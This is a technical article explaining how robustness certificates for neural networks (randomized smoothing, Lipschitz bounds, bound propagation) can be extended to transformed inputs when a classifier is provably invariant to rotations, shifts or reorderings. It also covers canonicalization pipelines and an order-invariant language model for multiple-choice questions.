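# Using a neural network's invariances to enlarge the set of inputs covered by a robustness certificate

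## Robustness certificates and invariance

A robustness certificate is a proof that a neural network gives the same prediction for every input in a specified set. The set is usually a small ball around one input, such as all images that differ only slightly from a given photograph. Many networks are also invariant to certain transformations of their input. For example, a network that classifies three-dimensional shapes may return the same label however the shape is rotated. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (Schuchardt and Günnemann, 2022) was the first paper to combine work on certificates and work on invariant networks, two lines of research that had developed in parallel for years. It uses the fact that if a network is provably invariant to a transformation, a proof for the ball also covers every transformed copy of the inputs in it.

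### Small changes that flip a prediction

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model err, and it is often too small for a person to notice. According to *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on certifiable networks (Brau, Piras et al., 2026), two research groups found such perturbations independently, one while studying how to evade classifiers at test time and the other while examining deep image classifiers. Random noise of the same size usually doesn't change the prediction, and it takes a deliberate search to find the direction in which a tiny step does.

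Ordinary testing is therefore a weak guide to robustness. Suppose a tester tries a million small random perturbations of a photograph and the label never changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If each can rise by one step, fall by one step or stay the same, there are 3^150,528 variants, a number with more than 71,000 digits. A million trials cover almost none of them, and the variants that fool the network may be so rare that random sampling almost never finds them.

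Searching with an attack algorithm works better than random draws, but a failed search still doesn't show that the model is robust, because the attack may have been poor. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, point to a series of defences that withstood the attacks of their day but failed against stronger ones. Adversarial training, which trains the network on the worst perturbations an attack can find, makes networks harder to fool, but it gives no guarantee because the attack only approximates the worst case.

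### What a certificate asserts

Write f for the classifier and x for the unaltered, or clean, input. A certificate for a set B is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for all x′ in B.

The certified region B is most often a ball of radius r, meaning all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ < r, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. For images with pixel values between 0 and 1, Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel by the full 255 brightness steps, 100 pixels by 25 steps each, or 1,000 pixels by 8 steps each.

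A certificate guarantees that the network's prediction stays the same throughout the ball, but that prediction may be wrong. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and the method certifies at the chosen radius.

A model can also be robust without being certifiable, or the reverse, as Brau and colleagues stress. A heavily trained network may be very hard to fool even though there is no way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify because a simple formula gives the distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny. Most practical certification methods are also conservative, meaning that they sometimes fail to certify a stable prediction. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on the model's accuracy under the worst possible perturbation.

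### Three ways to obtain one

**Bound propagation** analyzes the whole set of allowed inputs at once. For each neuron in the first layer, it computes a range that contains every value the neuron could take, then uses those ranges to compute ranges for the next layer, and so on to the output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the prediction is proved to be the same for all allowed inputs. However, the computed ranges can be wider than the true ones. Suppose two neurons both copy the same input, which lies between 0.4 and 0.6, and a later neuron subtracts one from the other. The true result is always 0, but simple interval arithmetic ignores the connection between the two copies and gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors accumulate over many layers.

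Modern verifiers use tighter linear bounds and add a search called branch and bound, which *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes. The verifier splits the problem, either by dividing the input set or by fixing whether an undecided neuron is on or off. It then bounds each piece and keeps splitting until it has proved every piece or found a counterexample. The answer is exact if the search finishes, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly, since exact verification is NP-complete for networks with the ReLU activation, which replaces negative values with zero.

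*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN, a verifier of this kind, won the yearly competition. Second place went to a tool that its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The largest benchmark network has 138 million parameters, but the image classifiers for the standard CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet datasets have between 2.5 and 3.8 million, and the vision transformers have fewer than 80,000. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

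**Lipschitz certificates** rest on a bound on how strongly the network can amplify a change. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, review the theory. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. Now let the classifier compute one score per class, and let the margin be the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. For Euclidean distance the certified radius is

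r = margin / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the winning score can fall while the runner-up rises, and the gap between them can change by at most √2 times the length of the change in the output vector.

A large margin alone guarantees little robustness. Brau and colleagues plot an ordinary image network whose margin of 10.2 falls to zero within a distance of about 0.07, alongside a network with L = 1 whose certified radius on the same image is about 0.24. L is hard to determine. Multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a valid upper bound, but any overestimates in those constants multiply too. Luo and colleagues found, for example, that some earlier work had used a constant of 1 for the sigmoid activation, where the exact value is 1/4. In a network with ten sigmoid layers, that overestimate alone would shrink the certified radius by a factor of about a million.

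Designers of certifiable networks avoid this by giving every layer a constant of at most 1. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled such a design to two billion parameters. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, one model reached a certified accuracy of 41.2% at radius 36/255, or about 0.14. A second model, trained for larger perturbations, reached 22.4% at radius 1. Their ordinary accuracies were 57.0% and 41.0%, so the guarantee noticeably reduces accuracy.

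**Randomized smoothing** leaves the network alone and changes how one queries it. Take any base classifier g. The smoothed classifier f returns the class that g is most likely to return when independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ perturbs every entry of the input. Let p be the probability of that class, and suppose it exceeds one half. Cohen and colleagues proved that f keeps its prediction everywhere within

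r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function: Φ⁻¹(p) is the value below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28 and r is about 0.64.

The proof finds the worst base classifier consistent with p. Shifting the input by δ shifts the cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Of all classifiers that assign the top class probability p on the original cloud, the one whose probability for that class falls the most on the shifted cloud has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ. Its probability drops to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ). In the example, a shift of length 0.3 lowers it from 0.90 to about 0.75, and a shift of 0.64 lowers it to one half, where another class can win. Since the base classifier could be this one, knowing only p is not enough to certify a larger ball. The argument uses nothing about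 the internal structure of g, so g can be arbitrarily large and complicated.

For a real network, p has no formula, so one estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues ran the base classifier on 100,000 noisy copies of each input, counted the predictions and took a lower confidence bound on p, with an error probability α of 0.001. If the classifier assigns 90,000 copies to the winning class, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius falls from 0.64 to about 0.63. The certificate then holds with confidence 1 − α, so the procedure returns too large a radius with probability at most one in a thousand. The number of samples also limits the radius. Even when all the predictions are the same, certifying a radius of 4σ takes on the order of 100,000 samples.

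A Lipschitz network certifies an input in a single run, with no sampling error. Smoothing lacks these advantages but works with any base classifier. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) reports that these two families currently give the best results for Euclidean perturbations. They are also closely related, since smoothing makes Φ⁻¹(p) change by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, which is a Lipschitz bound.

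These guarantees assume exact real arithmetic, but the certifying program works with rounded numbers. Brau and colleagues describe a flawed implementation that certified 98.42% of a test set of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, although adversarial examples lay within that distance. The verification competition guards against such errors by awarding 10 points for a correct result and deducting 150 for a wrong one.

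### A point cloud and its symmetries

A ball extends equally far in every direction, whether or not a change in that direction matters. This can be a very poor fit for point clouds. A point cloud is a set of N points in D-dimensional space, such as a laser scanner produces. A program stores it as a matrix X with N rows and D columns, one row per point. For example, 1,024 points on the surface of a chair, with coordinates in metres, give a matrix with N = 1,024 and D = 3.

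Several operations change the matrix, but the object it represents is still a chair. A shift adds the same vector to every row. A rotation multiplies every row by the same rotation matrix R, which turns X into XRᵀ. Reordering the points permutes the rows but does not alter the shape, because the order in which the scanner listed the points has no meaning.

The rotations form a group, which is a set of transformations that can be combined and undone. Doing one rotation after another gives a rotation, each rotation has an inverse, and the identity rotation does nothing. (Combination must also be associative, which holds here automatically.) Shifts and reorderings each form a group too. A group action is the rule for applying the members of a group to inputs, and t∘X denotes the result of applying t to X. Applying t′ and then t must have the same effect as applying the combined transformation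 once. The distinction between group and action matters because the same rotation acts on a matrix of coordinates by the formula above and on a photograph by a different rule.

The orbit of X is the set of all inputs t∘X that the group's transformations t can produce from X. Under rotation, the orbit of the chair is infinite and contains the chair in every orientation. Under reordering, the orbit is finite but enormous. Two orbits are either identical or have no members in common, so the orbits partition the input space.

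A classifier f is invariant under the group if f(t∘X) = f(X) for every input X and every t in the group, that is, if it is constant on each orbit. Equivariance is the corresponding property for models whose output should change with the input. It requires f(t∘X) = t∘f(X), where the group also acts on the outputs. For example, if a network labels each point of a chair as seat, leg or back, reordering the points should reorder the labels in the same way. If a network predicts the direction the surface faces at each point, rotating the chair should rotate the predicted directions. Both definitions require exact equality, which data augmentation (adding transformed copies to the training examples) does not guarantee.

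The smoothing radius applies unchanged to matrices, with distance computed over all N × D entries. If the chair's points lie at a typical (root-mean-square) distance of half a metre from the vertical axis, turning the chair about that axis by an angle θ moves the matrix by 32 · sin(θ/2). A turn of 10 degrees moves it by 2.8, a quarter turn by 22.6 and a half turn by 32. The certified radius in the example was 0.64, so any turn of more than about 2.3 degrees takes the matrix out of the certified ball. Shifting the chair 2 centimetres sideways takes the matrix to the edge of the ball. Swapping two rows that hold points half a metre apart leaves every point of the chair in place but moves the matrix by 0.71, which also takes it out of the ball.

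Adding more noise is not a practical way to make the ball cover a half turn. The ball would need a radius of 32, and because the practical limit is about 4σ, σ would have to be about 8. For a one-metre chair, this means adding noise with a standard deviation of eight metres to every coordinate, and no classifier could recognise the chair under that much noise.

Schuchardt and Günnemann cite effective attacks on point-cloud classifiers that use only rotations and translations. Such attacks cannot succeed against an exactly invariant classifier, yet the certified ball for the chair includes rotations only up to 2.3 degrees.

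## From one certified ball to all its transformed copies

Let X be the clean input, B the certified region around it, and T a group of transformations. Under two premises, a theorem by Schuchardt and Günnemann extends the certified region from B to all its transformed copies under T.

1. The classifier f is constant on B: f(Z) = f(X) for every Z in B.
2. f is invariant under T: f(t∘Z) = f(Z) for every input Z and every t in T.

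Therefore, f(X′) = f(X) for every X′ in the union of the orbits of all members of B. This union is the enlarged certified region, and the guarantee for it is an orbit-based certificate.

If X′ is in the enlarged region, then X′ = t∘Z for some Z in B and t in T. Hence f(X′) = f(t∘Z) = f(Z) = f(X), where the second equality follows from premise 2 and the third from premise 1.

Neither line depends on the architecture of f, the shape of B or the method that certified B. The region could be a ball from randomized smoothing, a ball from a Lipschitz bound or a box from bound propagation. The argument extends a finished certificate without retraining or further queries to the network. In 2022, however, Schuchardt and Günnemann knew of no certificate for rotation-invariant models that worked by analyzing the network's internals, so they used smoothing. Premise 2 must then hold for the smoothed classifier,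 because the certificate covers that model's predictions. They prove that smoothing with Gaussian noise of equal strength in every entry preserves the base classifier's invariance to rotations, reflections, shifts and reorderings.

If the model is equivariant, the last step becomes f(t∘Z) = t∘f(Z) = t∘f(X). For the network that labels the parts of the chair, this means that the labels of a reordered and slightly perturbed chair are the original labels in the new order.

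The extension also doesn't reduce statistical confidence. If the original ball is correct, all its copies are correct too, so the error probability is the same for the whole set as for the one ball. Certifying 1,000 rotated chairs separately, each with an error probability of 0.001, would give a union bound of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 on the chance of at least one error, which is no guarantee.

*Conformal Orbit-Valid Trust Horizons for Equivariant World Models* (2026) applies the same reasoning to a different guarantee, which concerns how many steps ahead one can trust a world model's predictions. A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change after an action. Calibration data yield a horizon that, with probability 1 − α, is no longer than the one a fresh test would measure. If the model is exactly equivariant, both horizons are constant along each orbit, so calibrating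 on a region that represents the orbits gives the same 1 − α for the whole orbit at once. Without exact symmetry, the user has to collect new data outside that region or assume extra smoothness.

### Two points on a line

The smallest useful example is a point cloud with two points on a line, so N = 2 and D = 1. The input is a pair of numbers, or a single point in the plane. Suppose the classifier is invariant to shifts and the input is X = (0, 1). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified ball is a disc of radius 0.64 around X.

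Suppose an attacker adds the perturbation (5.1, 5.0), which turns X into (5.1, 6.0). Its length is √(5.1² + 5.0²), or about 7.1, which is eleven times the certified radius. However, most of the perturbation is a shift that both points share. Subtracting the average of the two entries, 5.05, from each leaves (0.05, −0.05), whose length is only about 0.07. The attacked input is therefore a shifted copy of (0.05, 0.95), which lies well inside the disc, so it must get the same label as X.

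Shifting both points by the same amount moves the pair along a diagonal of the plane, so the orbit of every pair is a diagonal line. The enlarged region is the union of all the diagonals that pass through the disc, which is an infinitely long strip 1.28 wide. A perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) stays inside the strip exactly when |δ₁ − δ₂| is less than √2 · 0.64, or about 0.91. So the strip contains every pair in which the second point lies between 0.09 and 1.91 to the right of the first, wherever on the line the two points are.

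The perturbation (0.5, −0.5) is only a tenth as long as (5.1, 5.0), but the certificate does not cover it. Its two entries average to zero, so there is no shift to remove, and its length of 0.71 exceeds the certified radius of 0.64. The classifier may well keep its label there, but neither the ball nor the symmetry proves it.

### How much larger the region is

Schuchardt and Günnemann describe the certified volume for shifts as infinitely larger, because the strip is infinitely long and the disc is finite. This somewhat overstates the practical benefit, since real objects don't appear infinitely far away. If the two points can move together by at most 10 units either way, the enlarged region has about 29 times the area of the disc.

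Volume is also a poor measure of protection against an attacker, who can choose the direction of the perturbation. The chair has 3,072 coordinates, so it can change in 3,072 independent directions. Shifts account for three of these and rotations for three more. A small change in any of the other 3,066 directions must still be shorter than 0.64 to stay certified. Invariance to reordering adds an enormous number of copies of the ball, one for each order of the points, but no new direction in which a small perturbation could be longer.

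Each copy of the ball has the same radius as the original, because shifts, rotations and reorderings preserve distances. It therefore makes no difference whether an attacker perturbs the chair before or after rotating it. The argument also works for scaling if the classifier ignores size, but shrinking the chair to a tenth of its size also shrinks the ball's radius from 0.64 to 0.064.

Schuchardt and Günnemann measured the gain on MNIST, whose handwritten digits they converted to two-dimensional point clouds, and on ModelNet40, which contains three-dimensional models from 40 categories. They added a random perturbation of length 0.1 to each test cloud and rotated the result by up to 10 degrees, repeating this ten times per cloud and angle. They then measured the share of cases in which the clean prediction was correct and the certificate covered the altered cloud. With σ = 0.1, this share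 fell to nearly zero at 2 degrees for the ordinary ball but hardly changed with the angle for the orbit-based certificate.

The collapse at 2 degrees occurs because that rotation alone moves the average MNIST cloud farther than any radius the experiment could certify. The cloud has a Frobenius norm of 10.67, so the rotation moves it by about 0.37, while 10,000 noise samples limit the certified radius to about 0.32. The experiment confirms the theorem, but it uses the kind of perturbation that the theorem handles best.

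Rotation invariance does not help against an attack that enlarges or shrinks the whole point cloud. Scaling has no rotational part, so the orbit-based certificate for rotation is identical to the ordinary one. In a test on MNIST with σ = 0.2, the rotation certificate reached at most about 0.62. When Schuchardt and Günnemann also used invariance to shifts, they could certify some predictions at 0.8. The certificate improved only because scaling a cloud whose centre is not at the origin also moves the centre, and shift invariance removes that part of the change.

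### Equal slopes along the orbit

The same effect appears in the gradient of the network's scores. *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* (Wang, Uddin and colleagues, 2025) studies image classifiers with built-in symmetries. Let m(x) be the margin between the predicted class and one rival class. The length of its gradient ∇m(x) measures how fast a small perturbation can reduce it.

Their first theorem is that the margin's gradient has constant length along an orbit if the transformations preserve lengths. For an invariant margin m and a rotation R, this follows from differentiating both sides of m(Rx) = m(x). The chain rule gives Rᵀ∇m(Rx) = ∇m(x), so ∇m(Rx) = R∇m(x). The gradient at the rotated input is the original gradient rotated, so its length is the same. Wang and colleagues point out that the theorem excludes scaling. If m(x/10) = m(x), the gradient is ten times as long at x/10, which matches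 the ball there having one tenth the radius.

The radius of a Lipschitz certificate is the margin divided by a bound on the gradient's length in a neighbourhood. The margin and the bound are the same at every copy of x, so the radius is too. This agrees with the orbit argument but does not make the radius larger. In their conference slides, Wang and colleagues call the bounds of equivariant networks "tighter" because one Lipschitz constant serves the whole orbit, whereas a standard network needs the worst constant over all transformed copies. This is an advantage for anyone who wants a single radius valid at every copy, but at a given image a standard network may have the smaller constant and the larger radius.

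Symmetry alone does not limit the slope. Suppose a classifier measures the gap between two points in whole millimetres and returns one label for even numbers and another for odd ones. It is invariant to shifts that move both points together, but moving one point by a millimetre changes its label. The proof in *Bridging Symmetry and Robustness* fails here because its last line equates the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of the orbit with the gradient at x, although the neighbourhood also contains inputs that are not on the orbit. According to the paper's appendix, equivariance does not constrain how the gradient varies off the orbit.

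Wang and colleagues also report large gains in accuracy under attack. They tested ten-layer networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with two standard attacks. FGSM takes one step along the sign of the loss gradient, and PGD takes several smaller ones. At a perturbation size of 0.01, the standard network classified 33.2% of the images correctly under FGSM and 11.0% under PGD. A network whose convolutional layers were all equivariant to quarter turns reached 73.0% and 65.0% without adversarial training. A standard network with adversarial training reached 67.0% under PGD.

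The orbit argument can't explain this difference, because a photograph's orbit under quarter turns has at most four members, so the certified region grows at most fourfold, and the attacks change pixel values slightly instead of turning the picture. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to smoother gradients, which would depend on what these networks learn and don't follow from invariance alone. Their other results are mixed. On photographs that already contained noise, blur or other corruption, the standard network averaged 7.3% under attacks of size 0.01. One design with a rotation-equivariant branch reached 13.6%, but the three other partly equivariant designs scored about 3%.

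### An estimated radius is not a certificate

Wang and colleagues express their guarantees in terms of CLEVER, a robustness score that Weng, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018). The score starts from a valid Lipschitz certificate with a separate constant L_j for the margin over each rival class j, so the radius is the smallest value of margin / L_j. L_j is hard to compute because it requires finding the steepest gradient anywhere in a ball with thousands of dimensions.

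CLEVER estimates L_j from random samples. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from the ball around an image, computed the length of the gradient at each point and kept the largest value from each batch. They then fitted a reverse Weibull distribution, an extreme-value distribution with a finite upper end, to the 500 maxima and used the fitted upper end as L_j in the formula. This estimate is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the true maximum.

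Weng and colleagues' tests show how the CLEVER score differs from a certified radius, which can never exceed the length of a perturbation that changes the network's classification. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, the score exceeded the length of a successful attack on 15% to 25% of the test images, depending on the attack's target class. For two other networks, the figure was at most 4%. Weng and colleagues note that the excess was usually small, which is reassuring if the score is used to compare networks but not if it is used as a proof.

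Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, constructed a case in which CLEVER's error can be arbitrarily large. Every input to a fragile network is first rounded to one of 255 levels. The rounding function is flat almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero at randomly sampled points and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust, even though it is about as easy to fool as before. Replacing the jumps between levels with very steep ramps makes the function Lipschitz continuous, as the theory requires, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps. Goodfellow concludes that an estimate of a bound should not be treated as a bound.

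*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018), by CLEVER's developers, defends the method by arguing that sampling many randomly perturbed images probably escapes small areas where the gradient is uninformative, and that using raw class scores avoids the saturation that flattens the final probabilities. It accepts that layers without a useful derivative, such as rounding, remain a concern. These arguments make the estimate more credible for ordinary networks but do not bound its error.

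A CLEVER score therefore cannot establish premise 1 of the orbit argument. Wang and colleagues' theorem shows that the true slope is the same at every copy, so an estimate that is too low at one copy is too low for all of them. If the supposedly certified ball contains an adversarial example, invariance means that every transformed copy of that example also fools the network.

### Assuming invariance and proving robustness to rotation

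Another line of research certifies robustness to a transformation, and it is easy to confuse with the orbit argument because both produce statements about rotated inputs. In this research, the network need not be invariant to rotation, and the task is to prove that its prediction for one given image stays the same for every angle in a stated range.

Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), in *Certified geometric robustness*, work on this problem for networks that detect runways while an aircraft lands. Their tool, Super-DeepG, constructs a set of images guaranteed to contain the picture at every angle in the interval, and a verifier then checks the network on the whole set. Other methods use smoothing but apply the noise to the angle instead of the pixels, because changing the angle alters pixel values far too much for an ordinary certified ball to contain the result. *TSS* (2020) gives this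 reason for transformations of this kind in general.

The ranges are usually small. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) tests its method on networks from the yearly verification competition. With a camera that rolls by 0 to 5 degrees, the method certified 61% of the MNIST images, 69% of the CIFAR-10 images and none of the traffic signs in a third dataset. When the camera pitched by up to 5 degrees, the shares for MNIST and CIFAR-10 dropped to 5% and 10%. Smoothing over the angle has covered wider ranges. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (2020) reports certificates for rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction on half the inputs from a restricted version of ImageNet.

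An orbit-based certificate covers every angle only because it starts from a network whose output provably does not change under rotation. Schuchardt and Günnemann use this invariance to certify arbitrary perturbations, including ones unrelated to rotation. The premise is realistic for point clouds, where a rotation matrix acts exactly on the coordinates, but less so for photographs. A quarter turn of a square picture only rearranges its pixels, but a turn of 10 degrees requires interpolation, which blends neighbouring pixels, and turning the picture back does not restore it exactly. Such turns do not form a group acting on the stored images, so a proof for a range of angles is often more suitable.

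A rotation proof for one input also cannot replace premise 2. A proof that the prediction for X stays the same at every rotation angle, together with a certified ball around X, covers only the ball and the orbit of X. It doesn't cover a cloud that an attacker has both perturbed and rotated, because neither result shows that the perturbed cloud keeps its label when rotated. In the two-point example, the corresponding result for shifts would cover only the disc and a single diagonal line through its centre. Covering the whole strip requires the classifier to be invariant at every point of the disc.

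## Proving that a network is invariant

Premise 2 of the orbit argument requires the network to be exactly invariant for every input and every transformation, so testing can't establish it. A proof has to come from the structure of the network, and it then holds for any weights that training produces.

### Invariance by construction

A common design stacks equivariant layers and ends with a pooling step. Transforming the input transforms the final features in the same way, and pooling removes the effect. PointNet, a widely used point-cloud classifier, applies the same small network to every point and then takes the largest value of each feature over all points. Reordering the points only reorders the rows of features, which leaves each maximum unchanged.

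Rotations need different layers. If the features are vectors in space, a layer can multiply each vector by a number computed from its length, because rotating and then scaling gives the same result as scaling and then rotating. Each group of transformations needs its own set of such layers, and Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, note that many of the usual building blocks take a lot of computation.

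Group averaging avoids special layers and makes any network h invariant:

f(x) = average of h(t∘x) over all t in the group.

Averaging h(t∘x) over every transformation t in a finite group gives a network that is invariant to the group. Replacing x by s∘x, for any s in the group, changes the terms to h(t∘s∘x). As t runs through the group, so does t∘s, so the average contains the same terms in a different order and its value stays the same. Computing the average takes four runs of h for the four quarter turns of a picture, but for all orderings of 1,024 points it takes 1,024! runs, a number with 2,640 digits.

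Averaging over a smaller group gives invariance only to that group. In *A Simple Strategy to Provable Invariance via Orbit Mapping* (2022), Gandikota, Geiping and colleagues tested a classifier that pools the features of four quarter-turned copies of each CIFAR-10 photograph. It classified 93.6% of the upright photographs correctly, but only 20.2% were classified correctly at every angle when each photograph was turned in one-degree steps.

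The output must also be something that can sensibly be averaged. Class scores and probabilities can be, but Karim and Chlon (2026), in *Robot World Models Are Not Invariant to How the Actions Are Written*, give a counterexample for directions. Suppose the correct direction is (1, 0), and three transformed copies yield the unit vectors (1, 0), (−0.9, 0.44) and (−0.9, −0.44). Their average, rescaled to length one, is (−1, 0), which is worse than any of the three. If the vectors cancel, the average has no direction. A network that predicts which way a surface faces would have this problem.

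A canonical map c sends every member of an orbit to the same representative, called the canonical pose. The pipeline is f(x) = h(c(x)), which needs only one run of h. Since c(t∘x) = c(x), f is invariant for any h. Subtracting the mean is a canonical map for shifts, and sorting is one for reorderings of a list of numbers. For rotations of a point cloud, Gandikota and colleagues use principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the points spread most. They centre the cloud and rotate it so that these directions line up with the coordinate axes.

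They tested this with PointNet on ModelNet40. When trained without rotated examples, PointNet classified 85.3% of the original clouds correctly, but only 10.6% on average over a grid of 256 rotations and 0.3% in the worst case. With the canonical pose, all three figures were 75.4%, as expected if the network is exactly invariant. The ten-point drop on the original clouds probably occurred because the network could no longer use an object's usual upright orientation. Removing differences in scale sacrificed almost no accuracy, which was 85.3% at every scale from a thousandth to a thousand times the original, whereas the ordinary network fell to 2.4% in the worst case.

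A principal axis can point either way. Gandikota and colleagues choose the signs of the axes from the coordinates of the first point in the list. The pose then stays the same when the input is rotated, but putting another point first can flip it, so the pipeline loses PointNet's invariance to reordering. Proving that the pipeline is invariant to rotation and that PointNet is invariant to reordering therefore doesn't prove that the pipeline is invariant to both. Schuchardt and Günnemann avoid the choice by averaging the class scores over all eight combinations of signs, or over all 48 combinations of signs and orders if two directions have such similar spread that their order is ambiguous too.

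### Canonical poses can jump

A simple canonical map for the chair turns it about its vertical axis until the first point in the list lies in the positive x direction. If that point is on the seat, one millimetre from the axis on the positive side, moving it two millimetres to the other side of the axis changes the canonical pose by half a turn. The input matrix changes by 0.002, but the matrix that reaches the network changes by about 32.

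Sorting points has the same defect. If the points (0, 0) and (0.001, 1) are sorted by their first coordinate, (0, 0) comes first. If that point moves to (0.002, 0), the two rows swap, and the sorted matrix changes by about 1.41. Sorting single numbers doesn't have this problem, because two numbers are equal at the moment they change places.

Dym and colleagues prove that a better rule can't fix this, because no continuous canonical map exists for reordering two or more points in two or more dimensions, or for rotating a cloud that has at least as many points as dimensions. They introduce their method with a simpler group, the shifts of a number by whole steps, where a short argument is enough. A canonical map c must send x to x plus some whole number. If c is continuous, that whole number can't jump as x varies, so it is a constant k and c(x) = x + k. Then c(x + 1) = x + 1 + k, which differs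 from c(x), but c must give x and x + 1 the same value because they are in the same orbit. The proof for point clouds uses algebraic topology, but the obstacle is similar, because following a loop of orbits leads to a different representative from the one at the start.

A discontinuous canonical map can therefore turn a continuous network into a discontinuous pipeline. Averaging over several poses, as with the eight sign choices, does not always remove the discontinuity. Dym and colleagues show that an unweighted average over reorderings preserves continuity only if it includes every order. No finite number of poses is enough for rotations in the plane.

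A weighted average over several poses can avoid the discontinuity. In the plane, one can average the network's outputs over the poses that align each point in turn with the x-axis, giving a weight close to zero to any point near the centre, where its direction is unstable. The pose still jumps when a point crosses the centre, but its weight there is zero, so the average stays continuous. For a cloud of 1,024 points, this takes at most 1,024 runs of the network in the plane, but the construction for three dimensions may need about a million. Invariance to reordering takes at most 3,069 runs for distinct points in three dimensions. *Adaptive Canonicalization with Application to Invariant Anisotropic Geometric Networks* (2025) also aims to preserve continuity, but makes the choice of pose depend on the task network.

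### Certifying the whole pipeline

Suppose someone has certified the network h on a ball of radius 0.64 around the canonical pose c(X). It is tempting to conclude that the pipeline h(c(x)) keeps its label within 0.64 of X. This would follow if c never increased distances, that is, if

‖c(X′) − c(X)‖ ≤ ‖X′ − X‖

for every X′ in the ball, because the canonical pose of each X′ would then lie inside the ball that the proof covers. In the chair example, a perturbation of 0.002 sends the pose 32 away, far outside that ball.

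The radius also shrinks where the map is continuous. If the first point of the chair is half a metre from the axis, a perturbation of length ε that moves only this point sideways turns it by about 2ε radians. The alignment then turns the whole chair by that angle, which moves the matrix by about 32ε. Adding the perturbation itself gives at most about 33ε, so the radius of 0.64 at the network guarantees a radius of only about 0.02 at the input.

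Sverdlov, Hordan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When and How to Canonize* that a canonical map never increases distances exactly when the distance between two canonical poses equals the smallest distance between the two orbits. With such a map, the certificate loses no coverage. Taking the absolute value of a number, sorting a list of numbers and centring a point cloud all have this property. In the example of two points on a line, centring leaves the clean and the attacked input 0.07 apart, so a certificate for the network after the centring step covers the attack. A map with this property is continuous, so Dym and colleagues' theorem rules out such a map for rotations and for reordering points in space.

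Some discontinuous maps work better than others for learning. Sverdlov and colleagues show that ordering points along a Hilbert curve gives much better generalization bounds than sorting them by coordinates. A Hilbert curve is a path that fills space and tends to keep neighbouring points together. Point Transformer V3, a leading point-cloud architecture, uses this ordering. But the ordering is still discontinuous, so the certified radius doesn't carry over.

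Group averaging is safer in this respect because the averaged network's Lipschitz constant is no larger than that of h. A Lipschitz certificate for the averaged network can therefore use the constant already computed for h, together with the margin of the averaged scores.

Randomized smoothing is another solution, because its proof doesn't require the base classifier to be continuous. Schuchardt and Günnemann treat the whole pipeline as the base classifier and add noise before the alignment step, so the usual radius applies to the original input even where the pipeline is discontinuous. Adding noise to the aligned point cloud would certify only the part of the pipeline after the canonical map.

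### A language model that ignores the order of options

Reordering the answers to a multiple-choice question often changes which one a language model chooses, although it shouldn't. *Set-LLM* (Egressy and Stühmer, 2025) modifies existing language models so that they are provably invariant to this reordering.

Such a model reads a prompt as a list of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each attention layer replaces a token's vector with a weighted average computed from the tokens it can attend to. This computation depends on token order through position numbers and the causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Removing the position numbers does not make the model invariant to order, because the causal mask alone lets the model reconstruct it.

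Egressy and Stühmer therefore remove both, so the model treats the prompt as an unordered bag of words. They then restore the order that matters. New position numbers run normally through ordinary text, but every answer option starts from the same number. A new mask lets the tokens of the prompt attend to each other in both directions, except that tokens in one option can't attend to tokens in another. Without this exception, the model would give the same output for a prompt with the options "Paris is great" and "London is awful" as for one with the adjectives swapped, because both prompts contain the same tokens at the same positions.

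Their theorem states that each attention layer with these changes is equivariant to reordering the options. When an option moves, each of its tokens keeps its position number and attends to the same tokens as before. The weighted average for each token therefore has the same terms and weights, so the layer outputs the same vectors in a new order. The answer's tokens attend to all the options, and a sum over the options doesn't depend on their order, so the model's output is invariant. The prompt must not number the options, because reordering them would then change which label each option has.

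The table gives the accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small open model, on the ARC-Challenge science questions after fine-tuning. Under "Worst order", a question counts as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order. Guessing gives an accuracy of 25%.

| Version of the model | Runs per question with four options | Average over orders | Worst order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original design | 1 | 55.2% | 23.7% |
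| Original design, majority vote over all orders | 24 | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Bag of words | 1 | 32.1% | 32.1% |
| New positions, no separation of options | 1 | 51.3% | 51.3% |
| Set-LLM | 1 | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| Set-LLM with extra pretraining | 1 | 65.0% | 65.0% |

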